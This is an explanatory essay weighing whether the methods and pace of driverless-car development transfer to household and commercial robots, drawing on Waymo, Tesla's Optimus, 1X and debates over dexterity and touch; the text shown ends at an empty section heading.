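# Does progress in driverless cars carry over to household and commercial robots?

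## Driverless cars, household robots and the terms used to compare them

A driverless car can drive with nobody at the wheel, within stated limits of place, road, speed and weather. A household robot is a machine that does physical work in a home, and the most familiar example is the disc-shaped robot vacuum. Both have sensors, a computer that uses the sensor data to work out what is nearby, and motors that move the machine in response. Some of the engineers who worked for years on driverless cars have since moved to robots. These connections raise the question of whether the success of driverless cars is evidence about when, or if, more capable robots will arrive in homes and workplaces.

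Driverless taxis are now a sizable business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, served 15 American cities and averaged more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) describes the expansion of two of Waymo's competitors abroad, the Chinese companies WeRide and Pony.ai.

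Robots in the home are far more numerous. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, most of them domestic, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release from the industry's trade body. The previous year's figures, in the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), show how lopsided the category is. Robots for domestic tasks made up 97 per cent of about 20.1 million units. Robots for care at home came to 536 in the whole world. The federation's explanation is that care robots must cope with less structured surroundings and meet higher demands for safety and reliability. (It surveys a different sample of suppliers each year and warns against comparing one report with the next, so the two totals do not give a growth rate.)

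Almost all of these machines are narrow robots, meaning that each does one task in one kind of place. A general-purpose household robot would do many different chores in any home, and no such robot is in wide use. The definition does not depend on shape, so the robot might have legs or wheels, two arms or four. Laundry is the standard example of a chore it would have to do. According to a Deccan Herald profile of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, laundry is hard to program because the robot has to find its way around a home unlike any other, collect the clothes, separate the loads and clean the lint trap.

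Driverless cars came before towel-folding robots. This seems odd at first, because a car is heavy and moves fast enough to kill people, while a badly folded towel harms nobody.

### What makes a car driverless

The usual terms come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which together with the International Organization for Standardization sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines driving as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave. The levels depend on who does each part of the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works everywhere or only in certain conditions.

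| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Within limits |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Within limits |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to drive | Within limits |
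| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Within limits |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a human driver could manage |

At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway for an hour by itself, but the person behind the wheel is still driving. They must watch the road and correct the car at once if it errs, and it is negligent to read a phone instead. Level 3 lets the person stop watching, provided they stay ready to take the wheel within seconds of an alert. Level 4 is the first level that does not need a person to take over. If a part fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, the car itself must get to a safe stop. A driverless car is a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel.

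A level applies to whichever feature is running at the moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 0 on the next. The level describes how the manufacturer intended to divide the driving between the person and the car, not how well the car drives. A car could qualify for Level 4 by design and still drive badly, so judging the safety of driverless cars requires separate evidence.

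SAE International wrote its levels for road vehicles, but they also work as a rough analogy for household robots. A robot vacuum cleaner is roughly at Level 4, because it does all of a small job in a limited setting without supervision. A robot that does the laundry in *any* home is closer to Level 5, a standard that Waymo's taxis don't meet either, because they operate only within set service areas. Part of the gap between cars and household robots therefore comes from holding the robots to a higher standard. It is hard to say how much, because even a robot that did the laundry only in, say, single-storey flats with a front-loading machine would be a remarkable product, and nobody sells one in quantity.

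### The other shared terms

A machine's operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. They can cover geography, road type, time of day, speed and weather. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Waymo's commercial service in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles in October 2026. A robot vacuum cleaner is usually meant to work on a single floor of a house, with no stairs and few loose cables.

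A safe fallback, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition", is the state a machine enters when it cannot continue. A driverless car with a fault might switch on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help. Sometimes it can only stop in its lane. A robot vacuum with a sock caught in its brushes turns off its motors and beeps. A safe fallback is less simple for a robot with arms, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous when the robot is halfway through lifting a pan of boiling water.

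Many of these machines get help from people at a distance, and the kind of help matters. In remote assistance, a person answers a query from the machine or suggests a path, while the machine keeps control of its own movements. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does all the steering and braking. The household equivalent would be a remote worker confirming that a heap on the bedroom floor is laundry, which the robot then picks up unaided.

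Teleoperation means that a person controls a machine's movements directly from a distance. A remote driver who brings a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard is teleoperating it, and so is a company employee who moves a home robot's arms to wash dishes. SAE International avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently. It prefers "remote driving", which it does not count as driving automation. Similarly, the International Federation of Robotics' *Definition Service Robots 2026* (2026) classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. The distinction matters when judging a video of a humanoid loading a dishwasher, because if a person is moving the arms, the video shows that the hardware can do the job but not whether the software can.

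Manipulation means grasping, moving and changing objects, as distinct from moving around them. Driverless cars do almost none of it, since their task is mostly to avoid touching anything except the road. Where a driverless taxi service needs manipulation, it employs people. Stumpf mentions that depot staff vacuum the cars and plug them in to charge. In a home, nearly every chore except vacuuming requires manipulation, from folding a shirt to taking the lid off a jar.

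A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on data from many robots and many tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Developers hope that a robot with such a model could follow the instruction "put the cups in the sink" in a kitchen it has never been in, without an engineer programming it for those cups or that kitchen. The closest equivalent in a car is a network that turns camera images into steering and braking, though its range of possible actions is much smaller.

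The remaining terms concern safety. Rider-only miles are miles that a car drives with no human driver in it. Waymo uses them to measure exposure in its safety data, and had accumulated more than 270 million by the end of June 2026. The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, and Waymo reports a much lower rate for its cars. Home robots have no equivalent of either measure yet. Their hours of unsupervised work could be counted, but it is unclear whose accident rate to compare with theirs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use for a driverless taxi might be carrying passengers on the streets of central Phoenix at any hour, while for a home robot it would have to specify the chores, the kind of home and who else is in the room, including toddlers.

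### A short chronology

Neither technology is new. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a self-driving car on European roads in 1987, and Brooks and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building a humanoid robot in 1993, as the Deccan Herald recounts. By the turn of the century, humanoids were still far from ready to sell. The first commercial success in the home was a much simpler robot, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which iRobot, a company Brooks had co-founded, released in 2002.

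Two years later DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a race for vehicles without human drivers. *Physical AI* (Bouchard, 2026), written from the perspective of a company that makes robot grippers, gives the results of this and the later contests. Fifteen vehicles started the 142-mile desert course and none finished; the best of them covered about 7.4 miles. In 2005 five vehicles completed the course. In 2007 the agency moved the contest to an urban setting, with intersections, traffic rules and other vehicles.

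DARPA then launched a similar competition for robots, the Robotics Challenge, in 2012, partly in response to the Fukushima nuclear accident, where sending people in was dangerous. The robots had to drive a vehicle, open doors, turn valves, use tools, get through debris and climb stairs. Twenty-three teams competed in the 2015 finals, and three completed all eight tasks. That was a better result than in the 2004 desert race, but the two are not really comparable, because human operators guided the robots remotely over a deliberately poor communications link, while the desert vehicles drove without human help.

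Waymo opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, thirteen years after the urban race. Growth was slow at first, but weekly paid rides later rose from 250,000 to 500,000 in under a year, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported. Since 2025 companies have also offered humanoid robots to households. The Californian company 1X offers one for $20,000, and its employees control the robot remotely for part of its work. Full-size humanoids are still rare. The International Federation of Robotics puts worldwide sales in 2025 at about 7,000, all for commercial and professional use, and adds that most current applications are specialised and often depend on remote control.

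Driverless taxis opened to the public thirteen years after the urban race. Bouchard warns, with good reason, against forecasts such as adding the same thirteen years to the date of the robotics finals and expecting household robots in 2028. Robot developers today have better computers, neural networks and simulators than the desert racers had, along with two decades of other people's experience in running autonomous machines, which should shorten the wait. But robots come in many different bodies, must deal with a far wider range of physical contact, and have much less real-world data to learn from, which should lengthen it. The dates alone don't show which effect is larger.

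### Three views

People who accept this history draw different conclusions from it. Some expect the methods that made driving work to carry over: gathering data from machines in use, training large models on it, testing in simulation, and starting within tight operating limits before widening them. Others think that handling objects is a different and harder problem, and that success on the road is weak evidence that robots will manage it. A third group thinks that robots spread by doing one bounded task at a time, as the vacuum cleaner did, and that people waiting for a general-purpose household robot misunderstand how the technology reaches people. These views overlap. Bouchard, for instance, expects the engineering methods to transfer but the data problem to be much worse. The groups disagree about whether a robot that has learned in some homes can work in one it has never seen, and whether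 developers can collect enough data about touch and force when no everyday activity supplies it as ordinary driving did for cars. They also disagree about whether remote human help will dwindle as the machines improve or remain an ongoing cost, whether commercial robots have succeeded by becoming more general or by staying narrow, and what evidence would show that a machine with arms is safe to leave alone in a kitchen with a child.

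## The case that driving methods carry over to other robots

Tesla makes the boldest version of this case. The company sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving, runs a small driverless taxi service and has begun to build a humanoid robot, Optimus. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, treats the car and the humanoid as two forms of one machine, which takes in a lot of sensor data and puts out a few commands. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk to computer-vision researchers, he argued that the trouble for both is that they keep meeting small dilemmas that nobody could list in advance. For example, a Tesla that comes to a giant puddle goes round it in the oncoming lane, which cars should normally keep out of, because that lane is visibly empty. He said such value judgements are very hard to write into code, so the software learns them from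 a great deal of driving data instead. A household robot would meet similar dilemmas all day, such as whether a receipt on the worktop is rubbish, so a method that learns from examples looks promising for homes as well.

Elluswamy was more explicit in July, when he told investors on the *Tesla Q2 FY26 Earnings Call* (2026) that Optimus follows "the same end-to-end strategy that drives FSD: pixels in, controls out". The team behind the driving software now works on the robot. An owner would ask Optimus for a chore much as a driver now types in an address. Tesla has a strong financial interest in this approach working. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has predicted that Optimus will eventually account for 80 per cent of the company's value, according to Axios' *Musk* (2025).

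The chipmaker Nvidia sells to both industries. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists that humanoids would be wandering around in less than five years, and called this "a few-years-away problem". He said factories would probably adopt them first, because factory tasks are well defined and the surroundings are controlled, as Tuoi Tre News' *Nvidia CEO humanoid robot revolution is closer than you think* reported. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO* (2025) reports that he expected wide use in manufacturing within five years. Six months later Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* presents both forecasts.

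Jason Corso, a University of Michigan professor who co-founded the AI startup Voxel51, wants home robots to follow the "self-driving car playbook", but his version of it differs from Tesla's. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Corso (2026) advises developers to solve one problem at a time, as carmakers did when they went from basic cruise control to adaptive cruise control and lane following. He describes an autonomous car as several AI systems working together, a design that Elluswamy rejects. His history also fits ordinary cars better than driverless taxis. Waymo concentrated on systems that complete a trip without a human driver, according to *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov*, Buteau's collection of remarks by Waymo's co-chief executive. Corso's advice may still be right for homes, but it is closer to the argument for bounded tasks than to Tesla's position.

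People who cite driverless cars as a good sign for robots may be making any of three claims. The first is that components transfer, so the networks, chips and simulators that engineers developed for cars also work in robots. The second is that the development process transfers, so a robot company can find and fix failures the way a driving company does, even if it has to build every part from scratch. The third is that the pace transfers, so robots will now improve and spread about as fast as driverless taxis have. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others, since a robot company could copy Waymo's process in every detail and still take thirty years to make robots that are widely used.

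### One network from camera to movement

Tesla most wants to reuse the single large neural network that drives its cars. A more traditional driving system divides the work among modules: one finds the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and another plans a path. Elluswamy objects that information gets lost at each handover. Tesla's network instead takes in all the input and produces the next action. In his rough example, seven cameras and half a minute of history come to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network must reduce to two, one for steering and one for acceleration. The danger is that the network will learn to respond to the wrong cause, for example by braking because the branches of a tree are shaking. Tesla tries to prevent this by training the network on large amounts of data from its customers' cars, especially data on unusual situations.

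The network also has to predict what other things will do. In one of Elluswamy's clips, a car ahead loses its grip on a slippery road and slides out of the Tesla's path towards a barrier. The Tesla begins to slow down before the other car hits the barrier and comes back across the road, whereas a simple collision-avoidance rule would treat that car as getting out of the way. For Optimus, the nearest example is a network that generates video of the robot walking through a factory and can show what the view would be if it turned left instead of right. This is a case of transfer, but walking through a building is the part of a humanoid's work that most resembles driving.

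Elluswamy's best evidence that the approach generalises comes from China, where Tesla first released its software without training it on any Chinese data. Customers' videos show it reversing along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. That is impressive, but a driver was there to correct it, and the task and the kind of vehicle were the same as in America.

There is much less evidence that driving methods work for manipulation. In September 2026 the Optimus robots at work in Tesla's factories were still following programs for specific tasks, according to a report by The Information cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). A month later Musk said that Tesla was still working through problems with the robot's AI architecture (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). One possible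 reason is that Elluswamy's car needs only two outputs, whereas a robot with arms and fingers needs one for every joint.

The success of driverless cars also supports this design less than one might expect, because most of that success is Waymo's, and Waymo warns against the design. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. He points out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate, and that a moving car can't simply start over when that happens. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it has a long lead to protect. Still, Tesla's taxis had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision by July, compared with Waymo's 270 million rider-only miles. Waymo does use large learned models, but it disagrees with Tesla about whether to trust one network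 with the whole job. The description of Training Data's podcast interview *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026) mentions one foundation model that powers the driver, the simulator and a "critic".

### Recording a failure and replaying it

The evidence is better for the development process, especially for how driving companies handle failures. Bouchard recommends the same process to robot makers. When a machine fails in use, the company saves the data and recreates the scene in simulation. Engineers change the software and test it on that scene and thousands of variations. If the new software passes, they send it to the fleet and keep the scene in a library of tests for later releases.

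Elluswamy gave an example of part of this loop. A Tesla passed fairly close to someone walking a dog at night, and the person in the car intervened. Tesla later ran newer software on the same scene, and the car gave the pedestrian more room.

The original recording alone could not have shown this, because it contains only what the cameras saw from the car's original path. When the new software steers differently, Tesla uses a second neural network to generate the images that the cameras would have captured. The driving network takes in images and produces an action, while this simulator takes in earlier images and an action and produces the next images, so Tesla can train both on the same recordings. Engineers then connect the two in a loop, so that the simulator generates new images after each action and the driving network uses them to choose the next one. They can also alter a scene, for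 instance by making a car suddenly cut in on an otherwise ordinary highway.

Nvidia has built a simulator of this kind too. Its paper, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), explains that simulators which reconstruct recorded scenes can look like photographs but struggle with new or fast-changing scenes. *World Modeling for Physical AI*, by kashyap7x, describes how developers used World Engine to generate near-misses and sudden cut-ins, then trained driving software further on them. The software went on to drive 200 kilometres in Shanghai with no manual intervention. The result is encouraging, but 200 kilometres is a day's driving at most, far too little to show how the software handles rare events.

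In household robotics, 1X similarly compares versions of its robot's controller inside a learned simulator. This might show, for example, that one version does worse than another when an object faces a certain way. The company's paper, *1X World Model*, links this work to driving by citing *Learning to Drive from a World Model* by Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), who trained a driving system inside a simulator of this kind.

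However, cars and robots seem to be drawing on the same general advances in AI, rather than robots simply inheriting methods from cars. 1X also cites simulated video games and programs that turn text into video. Waymo's latest simulator builds on Genie 3, a general model trained on a huge, varied collection of videos. Waymo (2026) chose it because a simulator trained only on the company's own driving learns little about situations its cars have never met. Nvidia offers its Cosmos models for training and testing both cars and robots, according to NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse*. These shared advances are good news for robots, but they make progress in driving weaker evidence that robots will progress too, because driving may have needed less from them than housework does.

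A driving simulator mostly needs only convincing images, since driving involves almost no manipulation. A simulator for folding shirts must also reproduce the friction and softness of cloth accurately. Scientific American lists friction and soft materials among the reasons why tasks that are easy in simulation can fail in reality.

### Safety limits and fleets

Because learned driving software may occasionally do something strange, driving companies also surround it with simpler mechanisms whose behaviour engineers can specify exactly, such as boundaries, fault detectors and a safe fallback. Bouchard thinks robot makers can adopt this whole arrangement. The edge of Waymo's service area is one such boundary. Tesla's cars have a different safeguard, a pair of computers with separate power supplies. Each runs a copy of the driving network and checks the other, and either can drive if the other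 fails. This should protect passengers much better from a failed chip than from bad driving decisions, since two copies of the same network will tend to make the same mistakes.

Lambert reports that Tesla keeps its factory Optimus robots in tightly controlled areas under supervision. This is the same idea with a much smaller boundary. But limits on where people may stand are hard to apply in a home. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, which is impractical in a small kitchen, though feasible in a factory.

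Finally, experience in running a fleet may transfer, which means updating software, repairing machines, reviewing incidents and helping machines that get stuck. Corso mentions Waymo's Fleet Response team, which helps the cars in situations the software has trouble with. 1X's nearest equivalent is its teleoperators. Tesla has experience with cars but has had little chance to practise with humanoids outside its own buildings, because it has kept most of its Optimus robots for testing, training and data collection.

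### Shared methods, different timetables

Bouchard sums up his position by saying that cars and robots "share a playbook. They do not share a clock." He works for the gripper maker Robotiq and published the essay on its blog. His position suits his employer, because confidence that robots are coming and the belief that gripping is the hard part both help to sell grippers. I don't think this makes him wrong, and he is open about judging everything from a factory's standpoint.

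Bouchard cites a comparison by the investment firm ARK Invest, which estimated that a humanoid's problem is roughly 200,000 times as complex as a robotaxi's. ARK combined the number of ways each machine can move, how often it must adjust its movements, and the variety of objects, tasks and surroundings it meets. Bouchard accepts only that the humanoid's problem is harder, not the size of the gap. Even that may concede too much to the estimate, because nobody knows how to convert a ratio of complexity into years of work.

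Waymo's history is a better guide to the pace. Google's original driving project had two targets, 100,000 autonomous miles and ten 100-mile routes without intervention, and met both in about 18 months, according to Buteau. Getting from a demonstration to a product took about 15 years. According to *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, Summify's summary of a talk, Dolgov says that a working demonstration is at most 1 per cent of the work, and that each advance in AI makes the early demonstrations easier while the rare and dangerous cases still take patient work. If robots follow the same pattern, a convincing video of a humanoid doing chores is little help in predicting when anyone will be able to buy one that works.

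Tesla's schedule is slow for a company that already has the driving software. Early in 2026 Musk admitted that no Optimus robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factories, as Electrek reported. By August Tesla was building several hundred a week. In October Musk said the first deliveries to outside customers would come around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs. He named the AI, the hands and the robot's durability as unsolved problems. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant use, and Tesla is still trying to make sure the robot won't wear out after a month. Experience with driving software helps very little with the hands or durability.

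Optimus's AI still needs training data. In July Elluswamy compared Tesla's factory workers to its fleet of cars, because Optimus could learn by observing them, and he expected the robots' own practice to close any "minor form factor gaps" between human bodies and the machine. The comparison is loose, because a car records the steering and braking that its software must learn to produce, while a video of a worker's hands doesn't record the forces involved. By October the robots' own practice had become much more important to the plan. "We actually need to make a lot of Optimi," Musk said, and he put the number at 10,000 to 20,000 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Customers paid for the cars that supplied Tesla's driving data and drove them every day for their own reasons, but Tesla will have to pay for these robots itself, before they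 can do much that a customer would want.

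## The case that handling objects is a different and harder problem

People who doubt that driverless cars are a good guide to household robots usually point first to physical contact. Unlike a driverless car, a household robot must touch things to do anything useful, and the result depends on properties that a camera may not show, such as how slippery a plate is or how firmly a lid is stuck.

A robot also has far more to control than a car's steering and speed. The repair site iFixit's specifications for NEO, 1X's household humanoid, add up to 75 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, 44 of them in the hands.

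Humanoids with dozens of joints have become very good at moving their own bodies, so the number of joints can't be the main reason robots are harder than cars. In 2026 one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026). The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. In the same article, Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, says dancing is easier than most work because "the floor doesn't do anything." By contrast, a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each react differently when a robot picks them up.

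### A wet glass and a left turn

Suppose a robot has to take a wet glass out of a dishwasher, holding it between two fingertips. The glass weighs 300 grams, so gravity pulls it down with a force of about 3 newtons. Friction at each fingertip can support at most μN, where N is the force of the squeeze and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the two surfaces grip each other. To lift the glass, the robot needs 2μN to be at least 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5 when the glass is dry and 0.2 when it is covered in water and detergent (both values are illustrative), the robot must squeeze with at least 3 newtons to lift the dry glass and 7.5 newtons to lift the wet one. The two may look the same on camera, and a robot that always squeezes hard will eventually crack a wine glass.

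The forces can also change during the lift. If the base of the glass has caught on a prong of the rack, the fingers have to pull against the prong as well as lift the weight, and they may slip. A person feels the snag and tilts the glass. Small errors matter too. A finger that arrives a centimetre to one side may knock over the next glass, leaving the robot with a different arrangement from the one it planned for. A wet cloth would be harder to handle than a glass, because it would change shape as the robot lifted it.

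In an unprotected left turn, by contrast, a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. If the turn takes five seconds and the next oncoming car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, that car will cover about 70 metres, so the gap has to be longer than that by some margin. The hard part is predicting people, such as a driver who speeds up or a pedestrian who steps out. But the driverless car can measure the position and speed of everything in view before it commits itself, whereas the robot often has to disturb the glass to find out whether it is stuck. The car can also wait for a better gap, and it can usually be ten centimetres off its intended path without consequences.

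Handling objects is easier than driving in one important way, because a robot that misses a glass can open its fingers and try again, while a car can't undo a bad turn. *dexterous feedback*, a blog post by sscheele, who has worked on robotic insertion tasks, suggests that current general-purpose robot models work as well as they do mainly because they can see that they have missed and try again. A broken glass is also much less serious than a collision. Handling objects may therefore require less reliability than driving, though this is more true for socks than for knives or hot oil.

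### Moravec's observation

Long before driverless taxis existed, roboticists noticed that machines struggle with things people find easy. Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. He thought this was because sensing and movement had evolved over a billion years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000. People in the robotics industry still cite him. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports a venture capitalist paraphrasing him at a conference, and adds that many robots still have trouble picking up a glass of water.

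Moravec's paradox is weak evidence about the future. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has tested it, and that it seems true partly because researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Computer vision was a standard example of something that would stay hard for machines, but deep learning transformed it in about 2012. Driverless cars also fit the paradox poorly, because most of what they do is perception and mobility, which are supposed to be hard for machines.

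*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, reinterprets the paradox as a shortage of data. People don't write instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and it is hard to put into words, so the web contains very little for a robot to learn from. If this is right, the difficulty should shrink as companies collect the missing data, though they disagree about which data are missing.

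### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks thinks the missing data are about touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he attacked the plan to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people, which he attributed to Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure. Brooks knows the problem well from his own humanoids, but he has a stake in the argument, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids.

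The companies' hope rests on earlier successes of end-to-end learning, the approach behind Tesla's driving software, which is supposed to start from raw data. Brooks replies that in the three great successes the input wasn't raw:

- For speech, engineers cut the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds, boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, and split each frame into frequency bands before any learning starts.
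- For images, they arrange the pixels in a grid and use a network that looks for the same patterns everywhere, so that a cat in the lower left counts as the same thing as a cat at the top. The design imitates findings about the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- For text, a program splits the words into about 50,000 kinds of fragment, and the language model turns each fragment into a long list of numbers, 12,288 of them in the case of GPT-3.

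Much of this preparation grew out of older technologies for storing and sending speech, pictures and writing. Telephone companies, for instance, had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has ever had a comparable way to record, send and play back touch, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal to keep.

Touch data are also scarce for more mundane reasons. The newsletter This Week in Robotic Learning notes that collecting them wears out the device that does the touching, and that data from one touch sensor are of little use for another, whereas any two cameras produce much the same video. In Sacra's interview *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Xia, whose company is a robotics supplier, puts a complete camera at about $12 and a force sensor at thousands of dollars, and says that laboratories rely on cameras largely because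 they are cheap and easy.

It is less clear that robots can't become dexterous without such preparation. Of the three examples, language fits the argument worst, because software learns both the fragments and the numbers from text. Brooks also admits that researchers had expected language models to need some experience of the physical world, and that the models' success astonished him and many others. One of his readers asked whether enough video might produce a similar surprise in robotics. It might, but the reader also pointed out that language models had a whole internet of text to learn from, and no similar store of data exists for manual skills.

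Brooks's other evidence comes from the human hand. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch, and one kind of nerve ending detects the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons separately sense how hard they are pulling. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match from the table, and took about four times as long to light one.

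The experiment shows that people rely on touch. But the woman had learned the task with feeling in her fingers and then suddenly lost it, which is different from learning without it from the start. She also still lit the match, and a home robot that took half a minute over a seven-second job might be acceptable. Brooks says that speed isn't his point and that robots trained the current way won't learn such tasks at all, which is a much stronger claim than the experiment supports.

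Brooks also thinks that the robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Their software learns a policy, which maps current sensor readings to an immediate action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan of small steps and use touch to adjust it as they go. In January 2026 he was confident about this argument and the one about data, at least for the next ten years. He conceded that a further argument, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, might not hold up.

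### Robots that manage without touch

The best test of these claims came from Benjie Holson, then Brooks's colleague at Robust.AI, who published a "Humanoid Olympics" of fifteen chores in September 2025. He had noticed that robots that learned from demonstrations had no sense of touch, little control over individual fingers and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres, so he chose chores that he thought would require better abilities. Brooks used the list to show how far robots had to go.

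Within four months, Physical Intelligence had completed ten of the fifteen tasks, or eleven counting an orange that its robot peeled with a tool, which the rules didn't allow. The robots turned a key in a lock, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. Operators first demonstrated each task by controlling the robot remotely, which took under nine hours for most tasks. The company then used the recordings to adapt a robot foundation model that it had already trained on many other tasks. A version without that earlier robot training failed at every task.

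In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that the key and the peanut butter would require a sense of force, but these robots have none. Instead, they have a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the network can learn from these images how hard the robot is pressing.

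This seriously weakens Brooks's premise that dexterity needs a sense of touch, at least for short chores done in clear view. It also counts against his view that policies are the wrong thing to learn, since these robots used them. The many videos of robots folding laundry are much weaker evidence against him because, as Holson explained in a passage Brooks had already quoted, a robot can fold towels and T-shirts by pinching and pulling, with its grip in plain sight and only centimetre precision.

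The robots were also slow and unreliable. They succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average, and Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Some limits were mechanical. For example, the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve the robot was supposed to turn the right way out.

Wrist cameras don't help when the point of contact is hidden. Scientific American gives the example of finding one shirt in a packed gym bag, which a person can do by feel. Holson says nobody yet knows how a robot should find keys in a pocket. A reader reminded Brooks of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she could not do many manual jobs, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pull out the right object unseen. According to sscheele, people who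 work on inserting pegs into close-fitting holes agree that a robot can't do this reliably without touch either.

Brooks's criticism of learning from video also still applies, because Physical Intelligence's demonstrations came from people controlling the robot itself, which recorded the exact movements. A video of a person's hands doesn't contain those movements, as the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg points out in Scientific American, and reconstructing them in three dimensions from a flat picture is hard. Newer models may learn more from video. The startup Skild AI said in August 2026 that its model could complete a new task of up to ten minutes after a single video demonstration. Even so, a video can be enough to show a trained robot what to do but not enough to teach an untrained one how to grip.

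In January 2026, Holson set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including hammering in a nail, putting on a duvet cover and catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away. Catching the egg is an especially good test because the robot can't look at a failed catch and try again. About seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the tasks.

### Hands that can feel

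Some companies are giving their robots a sense of touch. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes a hand with 25 degrees of freedom, including three at the wrist. Motors in the forearm move it by pulling on tendons. Robot hands commonly use gear ratios of 100:1 or more, and the friction in such gears masks contact forces at the motor. 1X uses ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, so a push on a finger turns the motor, and the robot can measure how hard the push was. Sensors in the skin measure pressure, the location of the contact, and shear, the sideways force that indicates that an object is about to slip. 1X says the robot can detect the slip and tighten its grip in time, as it would need to with the wet glass.

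1X accepts part of Brooks's case, saying that vision alone is insufficient for many tasks, especially with objects that are small, transparent, soft or partly hidden. Sacra's *Hardware-Software Co-Design Enables Dexterity* reports that Figure, one of Brooks's two main targets, has been adding touch sensors and palm cameras. Physical Intelligence's researchers disagree and think the main obstacle has been intelligence rather than hardware, according to the description of Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*.

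If 1X's hand works as well as the company says, it also weakens Brooks's claim that nobody can make jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real work. 1X reports millions of test cycles for its finger assemblies and has released videos of the hand picking up coins and plugging in a charger, but it gives no success rates. The company says that data are now the only barrier. That barrier is large, because no touch recordings exist for a new kind of hand. 1X hopes to collect them from the hands themselves. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* reports that the company has the capacity to make 10,000 hands in 2026 and plans to fit them to the first NEOs it delivers to households. The recordings would be the closest thing in robotics to the data Tesla gets from its customers' cars, though companies that use different sensors could probably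 make little use of them.

### How long it might take

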